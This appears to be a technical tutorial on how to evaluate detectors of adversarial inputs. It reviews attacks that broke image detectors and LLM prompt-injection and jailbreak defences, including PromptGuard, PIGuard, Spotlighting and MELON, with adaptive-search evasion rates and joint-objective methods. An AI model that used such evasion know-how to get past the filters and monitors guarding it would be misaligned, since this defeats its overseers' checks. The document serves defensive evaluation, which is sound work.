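Let *v*ₐ(*x*) be 1 if attack *a* finds a version of input *x* that achieves the attacker's goal and escapes the detector, and 0 otherwise. For *n* starting inputs,

loss rate = (1/*n*) Σ max over *a* of *v*ₐ(*x*).

Under attack bundling, the attacker picks the best attack for each input. The joint success rate, which is the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeds, cannot be lower than the success rate of the strongest single attack or higher than the sum of all the attacks' rates. For example, three attacks that succeed on 30%, 25% and 20% of inputs have a joint rate between 30% and 75%. It is 30% if the weaker attacks succeed only where the strongest does, and 75% if no two succeed on the same input. The separate averages don't show where in this range the joint rate falls, so the evaluator needs to keep the result for every input and every attack.

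The attacks should differ in how they search, because several versions of one method are likely to fail on the same inputs. An evaluator also needs separate tests to check whether a failed attack was simply weak.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner took ten detectors of altered images from seven recent papers and tried the three attackers they had defined on them.

| Attacker | Result for the ten detectors |
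|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Six were significantly less effective than people had believed |
| Perfect knowledge | All ten failed: five made the classifier no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple images |
| Limited knowledge | Attacks developed on substitute detectors also broke the defences |

Two of the detectors were trained on attacked images of handwritten digits. One was the classifier itself, retrained with an extra class for attacked images, and the other was a separate network. They caught 98.5% and 98% of the altered digits when the attacker did not know about them, but a perfect-knowledge attacker evaded both every time.

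The separate network required some care with the objective. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one imaginary classifier with an extra class, whose score was

(*D*(*x*′) + 1) × max over *i* of *Z*ᵢ(*x*′),

where *D* is the detector's raw output, positive when it considers the image an attack. The extra class then outscores all the others exactly when the detector would raise an alarm (provided that the highest raw score is positive). An ordinary attack that pushes the merged classifier towards a chosen wrong label therefore fools the real classifier and evades the detector together. They chose this form because it is mostly linear, so the search could still find a workable value of *c*.

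Since the attacks always succeeded, Carlini and Wagner compared the defences by how much an attacker had to alter the image, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. For digits, the average change was 2.05 without a defence, 2.26 against the retrained classifier and 2.31 against the separate network, so the detectors increased the change needed by roughly 10%. For small colour photographs, the increase was under 5%.

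The photographs also show why the zero-knowledge test comes first. To catch 70% of the altered photographs, these detectors had to flag 40% of the unaltered ones, even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade them. The builders had not claimed the detectors would work on such photographs, but anyone planning to use them there could have stopped testing after that result.

### Twelve defences for language models

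Researchers carried out a similar exercise on language models eight years later. *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, covers twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

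Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the researchers report that the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The 1% is not typical, because it comes from combining Spotlighting with a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching. The adaptive search was less successful on GPT-5 Mini, where it reached only 47% and 69% respectively.

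Four of the twelve defences are detectors that scan text for injections. The search attack used each detector's confidence score and decision, and could try up to 800 candidates per task. Each cell below gives the fixed attack's success rate, then the search attack's. These are joint rates, since an attack succeeds only if it evades the detector and the agent carries out the attacker's task.

| Detector | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
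|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |

(MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections. The Protect AI row leaves out tasks that the detector itself made impossible, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.)

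The first row is needed to interpret the rest. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a detector, so the zeros in that column don't show whether the detectors work. Under the search, PromptGuard made almost no difference on any of the four models. Model Armor and PIGuard both reduced the attacker's success, with PIGuard reducing it most, by 26 to 39 percentage points.

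With PIGuard, however, the agent running on Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a detector. It completed the same share with Protect AI, which by Liu's count flags 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. The researchers doubt that the filters' small advantage would remain at an acceptable false-positive rate. The study did not set all four detectors to the same false-positive rate before the attack, as a proper comparison would.

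The detectors also forced the attacker to make more attempts. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success rose from 13 without a detector to between 21 and 46 with one. The extra attempts could help an operator who blocks an account after a few alarms.

The researchers also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated search shared 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, and the researchers expect repeated runs to do considerably better. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

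An evaluator should count a scenario as lost if even one contestant beats it, because a crowd's best attempts can be a very good test of a detector. The share of all submissions that succeed is a poor measure, because it depends on who enters and how often they try. In the contest's PromptGuard challenge, that share was higher with the detector in place on five of the six models, and on one it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard itself surely did not cause so large an increase.

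### A detector trained against its own attackers

The two digit detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke had learned from attacks on the classifier alone. *Learning to Verify* presents one that learned from attacks on itself, and it holds up better. An ordinary image classifier names the class of an image. A second network, the verifier, gives its own probability for that class, and the suspicion score is

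1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose).

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. In training, the builders attack each image with an objective of the kind described above and teach the verifier to recover the true label from the result. For an image of true class *y* and a wrong class *r*, the attack minimises

CE(classifier, *r*) − λᵥ CE(verifier, *y*) + λₛ *G*,

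where CE is cross-entropy, a loss that is large when a network gives the stated class a low probability. The first term pulls the classifier towards the wrong class. The second pushes the verifier away from the right one. *G* penalises images whose effect on the classifier's internal activations differs from that of genuine members of class *r*, a pattern the builders call the class's signature. The weights are λᵥ = 1 and λₛ = 0.05. Because each attack targets the current verifier, the training examples change as it learns.

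The builders set a separate threshold for each predicted class at the 95th percentile of scores on harmless images, and the actual false-positive rates were between 5.1% and 5.6%. This is a worst-case test because they then froze the verifier and ran new attacks against it, even though training had used the same kind of attack. The attacks fooled the classifier at least 96% of the time, so the joint rates are only slightly lower than the bypass rates in the table. All figures are averages over three training runs.

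| Images | Limit on the change | AUC | Detection at 5% false positives | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | L∞ | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 64.5% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | L∞ | 80.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | L2 | 71.5% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | L∞ | 79.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | L2 | 87.9% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

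(Detection and bypass do not add up to exactly 100% because the deployed detector uses a different threshold for each class.)

The L∞ rows use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that most helps the attack and pulls it back within the limit. An informed attacker who stays within that limit beats the detector slightly more than half the time. Two other L∞ attacks, not used in training, had bypass rates within one point of PGD's on all three collections. That agreement is encouraging, but all three attacks end with similar gradient searches against the same detector. The results also don't include a combined loss rate, so we can't tell whether the attacks beat the detector on the same images.

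#### Two ways to limit a change

The L∞ limit of 8/255 applies to each colour value separately. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each one by up to 8. The L2 limit of 3.0 applies to the image as a whole. It caps the square root of the summed squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

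Which limit is stricter depends on the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Moving all of them by 8 steps gives a total change of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. The L2 limit therefore permits every change to these images that the L∞ limit permits. The L2 limit also permits larger changes, of nearly 14 steps per value if the attacker spreads them evenly. An L2 attacker could reuse the images that succeeded under the L∞ limit, so we would expect a bypass rate above 57%. SVHN images are the same size and show the same pattern.

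STL-10 images are originally 96 × 96 pixels, or 27,648 colour values. Spreading the same L2 budget evenly across them allows fewer than 5 steps per value, so changing every value by the full 8 steps would exceed the limit. If the researchers kept the images at or near their original size, this probably explains much of why the L2 attack is the easier one to detect on STL-10. The L2 rows also come from a different search method, similar to Carlini and Wagner's, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

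The L2 result on CIFAR-10 is worse than its AUC suggests. The detector catches 2.7% of the attacked images at a threshold where it flags 5% of harmless ones, so an alarm makes it slightly less likely that an image was attacked. An evaluation whose threat model permits both kinds of change has to use the 95.6% figure.

#### An AUC below 50%

The researchers also attacked four simpler detectors, targeting each one's own score. MSP flags an image when the classifier's highest probability is low, and the energy detector applies a similar test using all the raw class scores. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the classifier's internal features lie from those typical of a class. The fourth is a logistic regression on the classifier's activations. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit, their AUCs were between 0.6% and 3.0%, and their bypass rates were between 98% and 100%.

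These detectors did far worse than guessing because an attacker who minimises the suspicion score can push it below that of an average harmless input. In the first section's example of twenty emails, the ten harmless ones score 3, 8, 12 and upwards. If spammers rewrite all ten hostile emails to score 5, each scores higher than just one harmless email. Only 10 of the 100 pairs are then in the right order, so the AUC is 10%.

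An evaluator who reverses such a detector, so that it flags inputs with suspiciously *low* scores, would have to attack the reversed version before claiming any improvement. The reversal would catch the attack that has just taken place, but an attacker who knows about it would aim for a middling score instead.

An AUC below 50% is also a poor guide to which detector is better. On STL-10, the activation detector had an AUC of 37% and let every attacked image through. On SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 16% but stopped 3% of attacked images.

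#### Where the improvement comes from

A further experiment on CIFAR-10 removed the adaptive training and kept the rest of the design. The AUC under PGD fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The second network therefore helped only when it had trained on attacks aimed at it.

The signatures did not help detection. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, a verifier trained without them had a lower bypass rate (51.1% compared with 57.2%) and a higher AUC. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on unaltered images, but a builder who cares mainly about informed attackers would do better to leave them out.

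For a worst-case run, an evaluator should also change the training objective to include the suspicion score itself, since the detector applies its threshold to that score. The second term of the training objective rewards the attacker for lowering the verifier's confidence in the true class. But the finished detector accepts an attacked image only if the verifier is confident in the classifier's wrong class, and the verifier's confidence may have moved to a third class instead.

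### What changes when the attacker knows less

Most attackers outside the laboratory don't have the detector's parameters. They can attack a substitute and hope that the results transfer, but how well this works depends heavily on the substitute they choose. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured this for seven detectors of AI-generated images. The detectors had AUCs between 73% and 99% on unaltered images. The table shows results for three of them, named after their first authors, after attacks that could change each colour value by up to 16 steps.

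| Detector | AUC, attacked through its own parameters | AUC, most effective single substitute | AUC, least effective single substitute | AUC, six substitutes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 0% | 6% | 93% | 13% |
| Ojha | 0% | 8% | 88% | 12% |
| Cavia | 0% | 32% | 58% | 36% |

With full access, the attack took all seven detectors to 5% or below. An attack using a single substitute worked nearly as well if the substitute's design resembled the target's, but otherwise often achieved very little. Corvi's detector and its most effective substitute are versions of the same kind of convolutional network. The three least effective substitutes, which all left the AUC of Corvi's detector at 93%, use features from CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text. An evaluator who had tried only a CLIP-based substitute would have concluded that Corvi's detector was robust.

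An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can attack several substitutes at once. Attacking the other six detectors together reduced the AUC of the remaining one to between 2% and 36%. The best single substitute was sometimes more effective, but the attacker would need to know which one it was.

These figures look more severe than those from an ordinary evasion test for two reasons. First, Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real photographs as well as the generated ones, pushing each towards the wrong verdict. The AUC would have fallen less if they had altered only the fakes. Second, their "attack success rate" is the percentage by which the AUC falls, not the share of images that get past the detector. Corvi's 13% therefore counts as a success rate of 87%, although nobody set a threshold or counted evasions.

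The public version of the benchmark contains images made by attacking all seven detectors together. Eddoubi and colleagues tested nine other detectors on it. Two independently built detectors fell from AUCs of 93% and 78% to 34% and 15%, while the other seven kept between 56% and 75%. Eddoubi and colleagues stress that a detector that fails the benchmark is weak, but one that passes isn't necessarily strong. The same is true of any transferred attack. The benchmark is a quick first test, and a detector that passes it still needs to be tested with an attack made specifically against it.

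Knowing the defence can help even an attacker who already has query access. *The Attacker Moves Second* tests this directly on MELON, which runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On Llama-3.3 70B, a search that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With access to MELON's paper and code, the search succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the attacker ignorant of the defence therefore lowered the success rate by 19 points, which is useful but far from enough to make the defence safe.

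Testing with a fixed attack can also rank defences in the wrong order. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies software that estimates from sensor readings how many more cycles a jet engine can run. The attacker slightly alters the readings so that a healthy engine appears to need maintenance at once. With no defence, a single fixed alteration does this for 70.2% of healthy readings. The paper then optimises the attack again for each defence so that it stays below that defence's threshold.

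| Defence | Attacker's success, fixed attack | Attacker's success, re-optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis detector on the readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics check | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Estimator trained on attacked readings | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Detector that flags uncertain estimates | 23.5% | 92.5% |

The Mahalanobis detector is perfect against the fixed attack but fails on half the healthy readings when the attack is re-optimised. The physics check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life cannot increase and can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. It compares each new estimate of remaining life with recent accepted estimates for the same engine, which limits how far an attacker can move the estimate without raising an alarm.

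That limit also makes the 4.6% a different kind of figure from the other three in its column. Those three come from searches on 1,000 healthy readings, and a better search might raise them. For the physics check, Arunkumar and colleagues could directly calculate the largest change that escapes detection, assuming an attacker who can shift the estimate at will by up to 65 cycles.

The calculation covers an attacker who alters a single reading, when all the earlier estimates are genuine. An attacker who alters every reading can move the estimate a little each time. The check accepts each small change and adds it to the history it uses to judge the next estimate. Under this attack, 63.8% of healthy readings led to a call for immediate maintenance.

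## Checking that a failed attack was not merely a weak one

When an attack finds no evasions, either none exist within the permitted changes or the search missed them. The attack's success rate is 0% in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell from it which is true. For example, the Mahalanobis detector in the jet engine study looked perfect until the researchers re-optimised the attack.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* compares evaluating a defence to proving a theorem. A mathematician can reject a proof because of a mistake on line 9, without showing that the theorem is false. Readers should likewise be able to reject an evaluation because its attack was too weak, even if nobody has yet broken the defence.

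### How gradients mislead a search

Suppose an image detector flags scores of 60 or more, and its builder starts rounding every score down to a multiple of ten. This changes no verdict, because scores of 60 or more stay at 60 or more and lower scores stay below 60. But an image that scored 73 now scores 70, and so does every slightly altered version of it. The gradient is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never leaves its starting point. The evaluator records no evasions, although the same images would get past the detector as before.

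Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and a remedy for each:

- A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence rounds or compresses something. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but calculates the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced the troublesome step.
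- A stochastic gradient varies from run to run because the defence makes random choices. The attacker averages it over many runs.
- A vanishing or exploding gradient comes from a very long chain of calculations. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables so that the search avoids the chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand fully informed attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which give an attacker little useful guidance on how to change an input. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Builders can obfuscate gradients without meaning to, so an evaluator should check for this even in a detector designed in good faith.

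### Checks on the attack's results

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists several checks that can reveal a poor search. Most use the rule that giving the attacker more time, freedom or information should never make the best attack worse.

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of search steps | The success rate stays the same | The search stopped too early |
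| Compare many steps with a single step | Many steps do at least as well | The search is stuck or its steps are the wrong size |
| Permit larger changes | The success rate never falls | The search is faulty |
| Permit unlimited changes | The attack always succeeds | The evaluator is applying the attack incorrectly, or the gradient is useless |
| Compare full knowledge with query access | Full knowledge does at least as well | The defence is masking its gradient |
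| Try many random changes | They find nothing that the attack missed | The attack can be improved |

The rounded detector shows why an evaluator needs more than one of these checks. Doubling the steps leaves the attack's success rate at 0%, so the attack passes that check. But it still fails when allowed unlimited changes, which shows that the attack is faulty. An attacker with query access who tries large random changes may also succeed, which would show the same thing.

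The number of steps an attack needs varies greatly. On small colour photographs where each colour value can change by at most 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect a fully informed attack to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Query-based attacks can need more than 100,000. They see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so saving computing time is a poor reason to stop early.

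In the unlimited check, an attack on a detector should succeed 100% of the time, because an attacker who may change an image completely can replace it with an ordinary picture of the wrong class that the detector accepts. Such a picture is no longer an attack, so the evaluator has to suspend the validity check for this diagnostic and exclude these successes from the reported loss rate.

Evaluators should compare attacks input by input. Suppose an informed attack succeeds on 60 of 100 inputs and a query attack on 50. The informed attack does better on average, as expected. But if 15 of the query attack's successes are on inputs where the informed attack failed, there is a problem with the informed attack's search.

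A detector can pass all of these checks and still be weak. For example, query attacks often do badly against randomised defences, so their failure there is weak evidence about whether the gradient is masked. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had still begun to treat the absence of five common warning signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masked gradients.

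### Watching the search as it runs

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated some of this work. Their software monitors a gradient attack and raises a warning in any of six situations:

- The gradient is zero or the software cannot calculate it.
- The attack's objective is erratic. The software samples 100 points very close to the input and warns if the objective changes by 10% or more on average.
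- The search was still making progress when it stopped. The limit is an improvement in the last ten steps of at least 1% of the objective's total range.
- The altered input beats the substitute that the attacker worked on but not the real target.
- The attack fails even with unlimited changes.
- The attack found an evasion, kept searching, and returned a later version that does not work.

The last is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the projected gradient descent code of the four attack libraries most widely used at the time.

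They used the indicators to re-examine several defences, including two detectors, on 100 images each. Deep Neural Rejection, one of the detectors, adds an extra class for attacked images. Its robust accuracy (the share of images it handled correctly despite the attack) was 75% under the original attack. The indicators showed that none of the searches had finished and that unlimited attacks failed on all ten images tried. Some searches were stuck among images that the detector rejects. With more steps and a different objective, the attack reduced robust accuracy to 3%. Doubling the steps to 100 and restoring a missing rescaling of the gradient reduced the other detector's robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

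A warning about an attack is weaker evidence against a defense than an attack that breaks it. Pintor and colleagues also ran two standard attacks on six published classifiers that claimed to be robust. For each classifier, even unlimited attacks failed on at least two of the ten images tested, and they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. This criticism is fair, but we can't infer from it how far the robustness figures would fall under a better attack. They also state that an attack which triggers no warnings may still be too weak.

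### Planting an evasion for the attack to find

*Increasing Confidence* takes a more active approach. Its binarization test changes the classifier so that an evasion certainly exists, and then checks whether the attack can find it:

1. Take one image and the limit ε on how far the attacker may move it. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last.
2. Sample some altered images well inside the limit and others exactly on it.
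3. Train a new final layer to answer 0 for the original image and the inner samples, and 1 for the samples on the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every sample on the limit is a permitted change that flips the answer, so a good attack should find one.
5. Give a random search about the same number of tries, to measure how hard the test is.
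6. Repeat with other images. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%.

For a defence with a detector, the planted evasion must also escape detection. In the regular version of the test, the evaluator redraws the samples on the limit until the detector accepts them, but leaves the detector unchanged. Because the detector was built for a different classification problem, it may reject hardly anything in this one, so an attack that ignores it might still pass the test.

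The inverted version addresses this by using samples that the detector flags and reversing the detector's output. The attack must now change the classifier's answer with an image that the original detector would have flagged. An attack that isn't designed around the detector is unlikely to pass both versions, so the evaluator should require both.

The researchers tried the test on thirteen published defences with flawed evaluations, three of which used detectors. It would have flagged eleven. Two of those had not been broken before, and the test led the researchers to successful attacks on both:

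| Defence | Original attack's score | Improved attack's score | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier by Sarkar and colleagues | 4% | 100% | 60.15% | 1% or less |
| Detector by Yang and colleagues | 26% regular, 63% inverted | 99% | 99% | Below 12% |

The code that evaluated Sarkar's classifier did not freeze part of the network, so the classifier's behaviour changed during the attack. The researchers fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The original attack on Yang's detector did not account for the detector, and the researchers replaced it with an attack that used a joint objective.

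One of the two flawed evaluations that the binarization test missed used a sound attack incorrectly. It pushed each image away from the label the classifier had predicted rather than from the true label, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this because the modified classifier labels every image correctly before the attack. In the other case, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

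All thirteen evaluations were flawed, and the test caught eleven of them. This result measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, but not how often it wrongly rejects a good one. In four cases, the improved attack that broke the defence also failed the test. A low score is therefore a reason to look for a better attack, but it does not invalidate evasions already found.

The evaluator also has to choose the test's difficulty. The researchers recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random search then does almost as well, the attack's success is very little evidence that it is strong. Without this comparison, an evaluator could make any attack pass by making the test easy enough.

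Evaluators need to adapt the test for detectors built in other ways. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying any new attack on a model deliberately made vulnerable. For a spam filter, the evaluator could make a copy in which a few ordinary words have very large negative weights, and see whether the attack finds them.

### What a claim about detection implies

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to judge a claim before running any attack. It applies to a detector paired with a classifier, which together either label an image or reject it. The pair is robust at distance ε on an image *x* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every image within ε of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects that image.

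From such a pair, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image *x*′, it works as follows:

1. If the pair accepts *x*′, output the pair's label.
2. If the pair rejects *x*′, search for any image *z* within ε/2 of *x*′ that the pair accepts, and output the label of *z*.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

The proof is short. Suppose the pair is robust at distance ε on *x*, and the attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to *x*′. If the pair accepts *x*′, its label must be correct, because *x*′ is within ε of *x*. If the pair rejects *x*′, the search will find something, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *x*′ and the pair accepts it. Whichever *z* the search finds,

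d(*x*, *z*) ≤ d(*x*, *x*′) + d(*x*′, *z*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance between two images. The pair accepts *z*, and *z* is within ε of *x*, so its label is correct. The new classifier is therefore right under attack wherever the pair was robust. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The new classifier is impractical because it has too many images to search. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values may move by up to four steps in either direction, there are up to 9^3,072 possible images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be faster, but it might miss an accepted image, and then the guarantee would no longer hold.

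Such a slow classifier is still useful for judging claims about detectors. Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of training data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim that a detector is robust at distance ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim that a classifier has the same robust accuracy at ε/2, and the best results for classifiers are much better established.

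To make the comparison, Tramèr converts published results into a minimum robust accuracy:

1 − (error on unaltered images + false-positive rate + share of attacks missed).

For a detector by Raghuram and colleagues, this gives 1 − (5% + 20% + 19%) = 56%. The table compares that claim with one by Miller and colleagues and one by Roth and colleagues, all on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the best robust accuracy Tramèr knew of for an ordinary classifier.

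| Detector | Limit ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

The 75% matches the experiment in which a fully informed attacker's joint success peaked at about 25%. If no attack could do better, the detector would imply that a classifier exists that is two and a half times as accurate under attack as the best one known. It is much more likely that the attack was too weak. Twelve of the fourteen published detectors that Tramèr examined implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art.

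Most of the fourteen detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. The comparison does not count against a builder who claimed only to catch those particular attacks. The classifiers' figures also come from attacks, so they may be too high as well, but correcting them would widen the gap.

Passing makes a claim plausible, but the claim can still be false. *Increasing Confidence* lists the detector by Roth and colleagues, one of the two that passed, among the defences that later attacks broke.

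The argument requires a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the inequality used in the proof. It does not apply to a spam filter whose threat model lets the attacker add words but not remove them, because the search could not remove the added words to recover the original message.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives any other image within ε/2 of it a different label. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one detector has 37% at 8/255.

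### Detectors that remember earlier queries

An attacker with query access usually submits many slightly different versions of the same input. A stateful detector keeps a record of past queries and raises an alarm when new ones look like part of such a series. An adaptive attack called OARS defeated an early generation of these detectors. The papers introducing three newer detectors, GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, then reported that OARS never succeeded against them.

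In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues retested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They confirmed the 0% for OARS against AdvQDet, but their explanation makes it much weaker evidence that AdvQDet is robust. OARS adjusts its method according to which queries get through. AdvQDet flagged all but the first three of 700 queries, so OARS had almost nothing to learn from. An attack that did not depend on this feedback might still succeed.

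They tried other attacks, different limits on how much the attack could change the input, and repeated runs from random starting points. Restarts matter because a detector cannot store every query forever. QPA, for instance, clears its records every 24 hours, so an attacker can wait and begin again. The results below use an L∞ limit on colour values that run from 0 to 1, and success accumulates over restarts.

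| Detector | Attack | Limit | Restarts | Attacker's success | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Square Attack | 0.01 | 0 | 63.8% | 8.7% |
| GWAD | Square Attack | 0.05 | 0 | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QPA | Square Attack, modified | 0.05 | 4 | 67.5% | 20.1% |
| QPA | Square Attack, modified | 0.09 | 14 | 96.0% | 10.7% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 9 | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.09 | 21 | 75.5% | 53.0% |

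Square Attack is an existing method that relies on random changes. Ali and colleagues designed a new attack, DazzlePatch, to make successive queries look less alike.

Some of the highest success rates come from looser limits than the original tests used, so they are not the best evidence against the original claims. GWAD's original tests limited the total change to 10% of the image's overall size. At the 0.01 setting, 63.7% of the images became successful attacks that also met this limit, compared with 14.9% at 0.05. For AdvQDet, the fair figure is 39%, because its original tests used a limit of 0.05. QPA was originally tested mostly under L2 limits, where the ordinary Square Attack succeeded only 1% of the time, but the same attack succeeded 32.5% of the time under an L∞ limit of 0.05, without any restarts.

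Ali and colleagues also measured AdvQDet's false alarms, which its builders had not reported. On German traffic signs, which look much alike, it wrongly flagged 91% of the images of one speed-limit sign at a similarity threshold of 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 32%, which is still far too high for most uses.

Randomly cropping and resizing each image before AdvQDet examined it reduced DazzlePatch's success rate from 75.5% to 49%. In a single run at 0.05, the attack's success rate against the cropped version rose from 11% to 17% when the researchers increased the query budget from 700 to 5,000 and adjusted other settings to match. A determined attacker would therefore probably do better than 49% against an operator who adds random cropping.

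## Known-attack runs and the held-out attack test

In a known-attack run, nobody attacks the detector. The evaluator collects attacks that already exist, the builder trains the detector on some of them, and the evaluator scores it on others from the same families. A run has five steps:

1. List the attack families and write down what separates one from another.
2. Group the examples by source. All versions of one starting email, image or program go in the same group, and so do near-copies.
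3. Assign whole groups to training, tuning or scoring.
4. Train one detector on a mixture of all the families and set its threshold on harmless inputs.
5. Report the detection rate for each family, then the lowest and the mean.

Grouping by source stops a detector from scoring well by recognising material it saw in training. Suppose 1,000 advertisements each exist in six padded versions, and the evaluator randomly assigns 80% of the 6,000 messages to training. The chance that none of the other five versions of a test message are in training is about 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. A filter could then score well by memorising the advertisements, without learning anything about padding.

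Training a detector on a mixture of attacks can make it less accurate against each one than training on that attack alone, which is one reason to report results for every attack family. Granese and colleagues show this with a toy classifier that sorts points on a plane into two classes. One attack pushes points deep into the wrong class, and another moves them to the boundary, where the classifier is least certain. A detector trained on the first attack was 71% accurate against that attack and 62% against the second. A detector trained on the second was 87% accurate against that attack and 63% against the first. Training on both gave 66% on the first attack and 80% on the second. The mixed detector's lowest accuracy, 66%, was still higher than the lowest of either other detector, so it is the safer choice for a defender who does not know which attack is coming.

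### Leaving a family out

The held-out test repeats the run once for each attack family, leaving that family out of the builder's data. The evaluator should also remove harmless inputs that share a source with the missing attacks. Otherwise the scored attacks come from an unfamiliar source and the scored harmless inputs from a familiar one, and the detector can separate them by familiarity alone.

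The held-out family must not influence tuning either. For each held-out family, the builder has to repeat the choice of features, model settings and stopping point using only the other families. With ten families this means ten rounds of tuning and training, which takes little compute for a small classifier and a lot for a large one.

How much the held-out family differs from the rest depends on how finely the evaluator divided the attacks in the first step. If "adds ten words" and "adds twenty words" count as two families, leaving one out is a very weak test of how the detector handles new attacks.

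### Prompts from seventeen sources

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a test of this kind on detectors of malicious prompts. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions and attempts to extract a password. Two of the datasets use the same password task, so Fomin merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. The detector is a linear probe that reads the internal signals of the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

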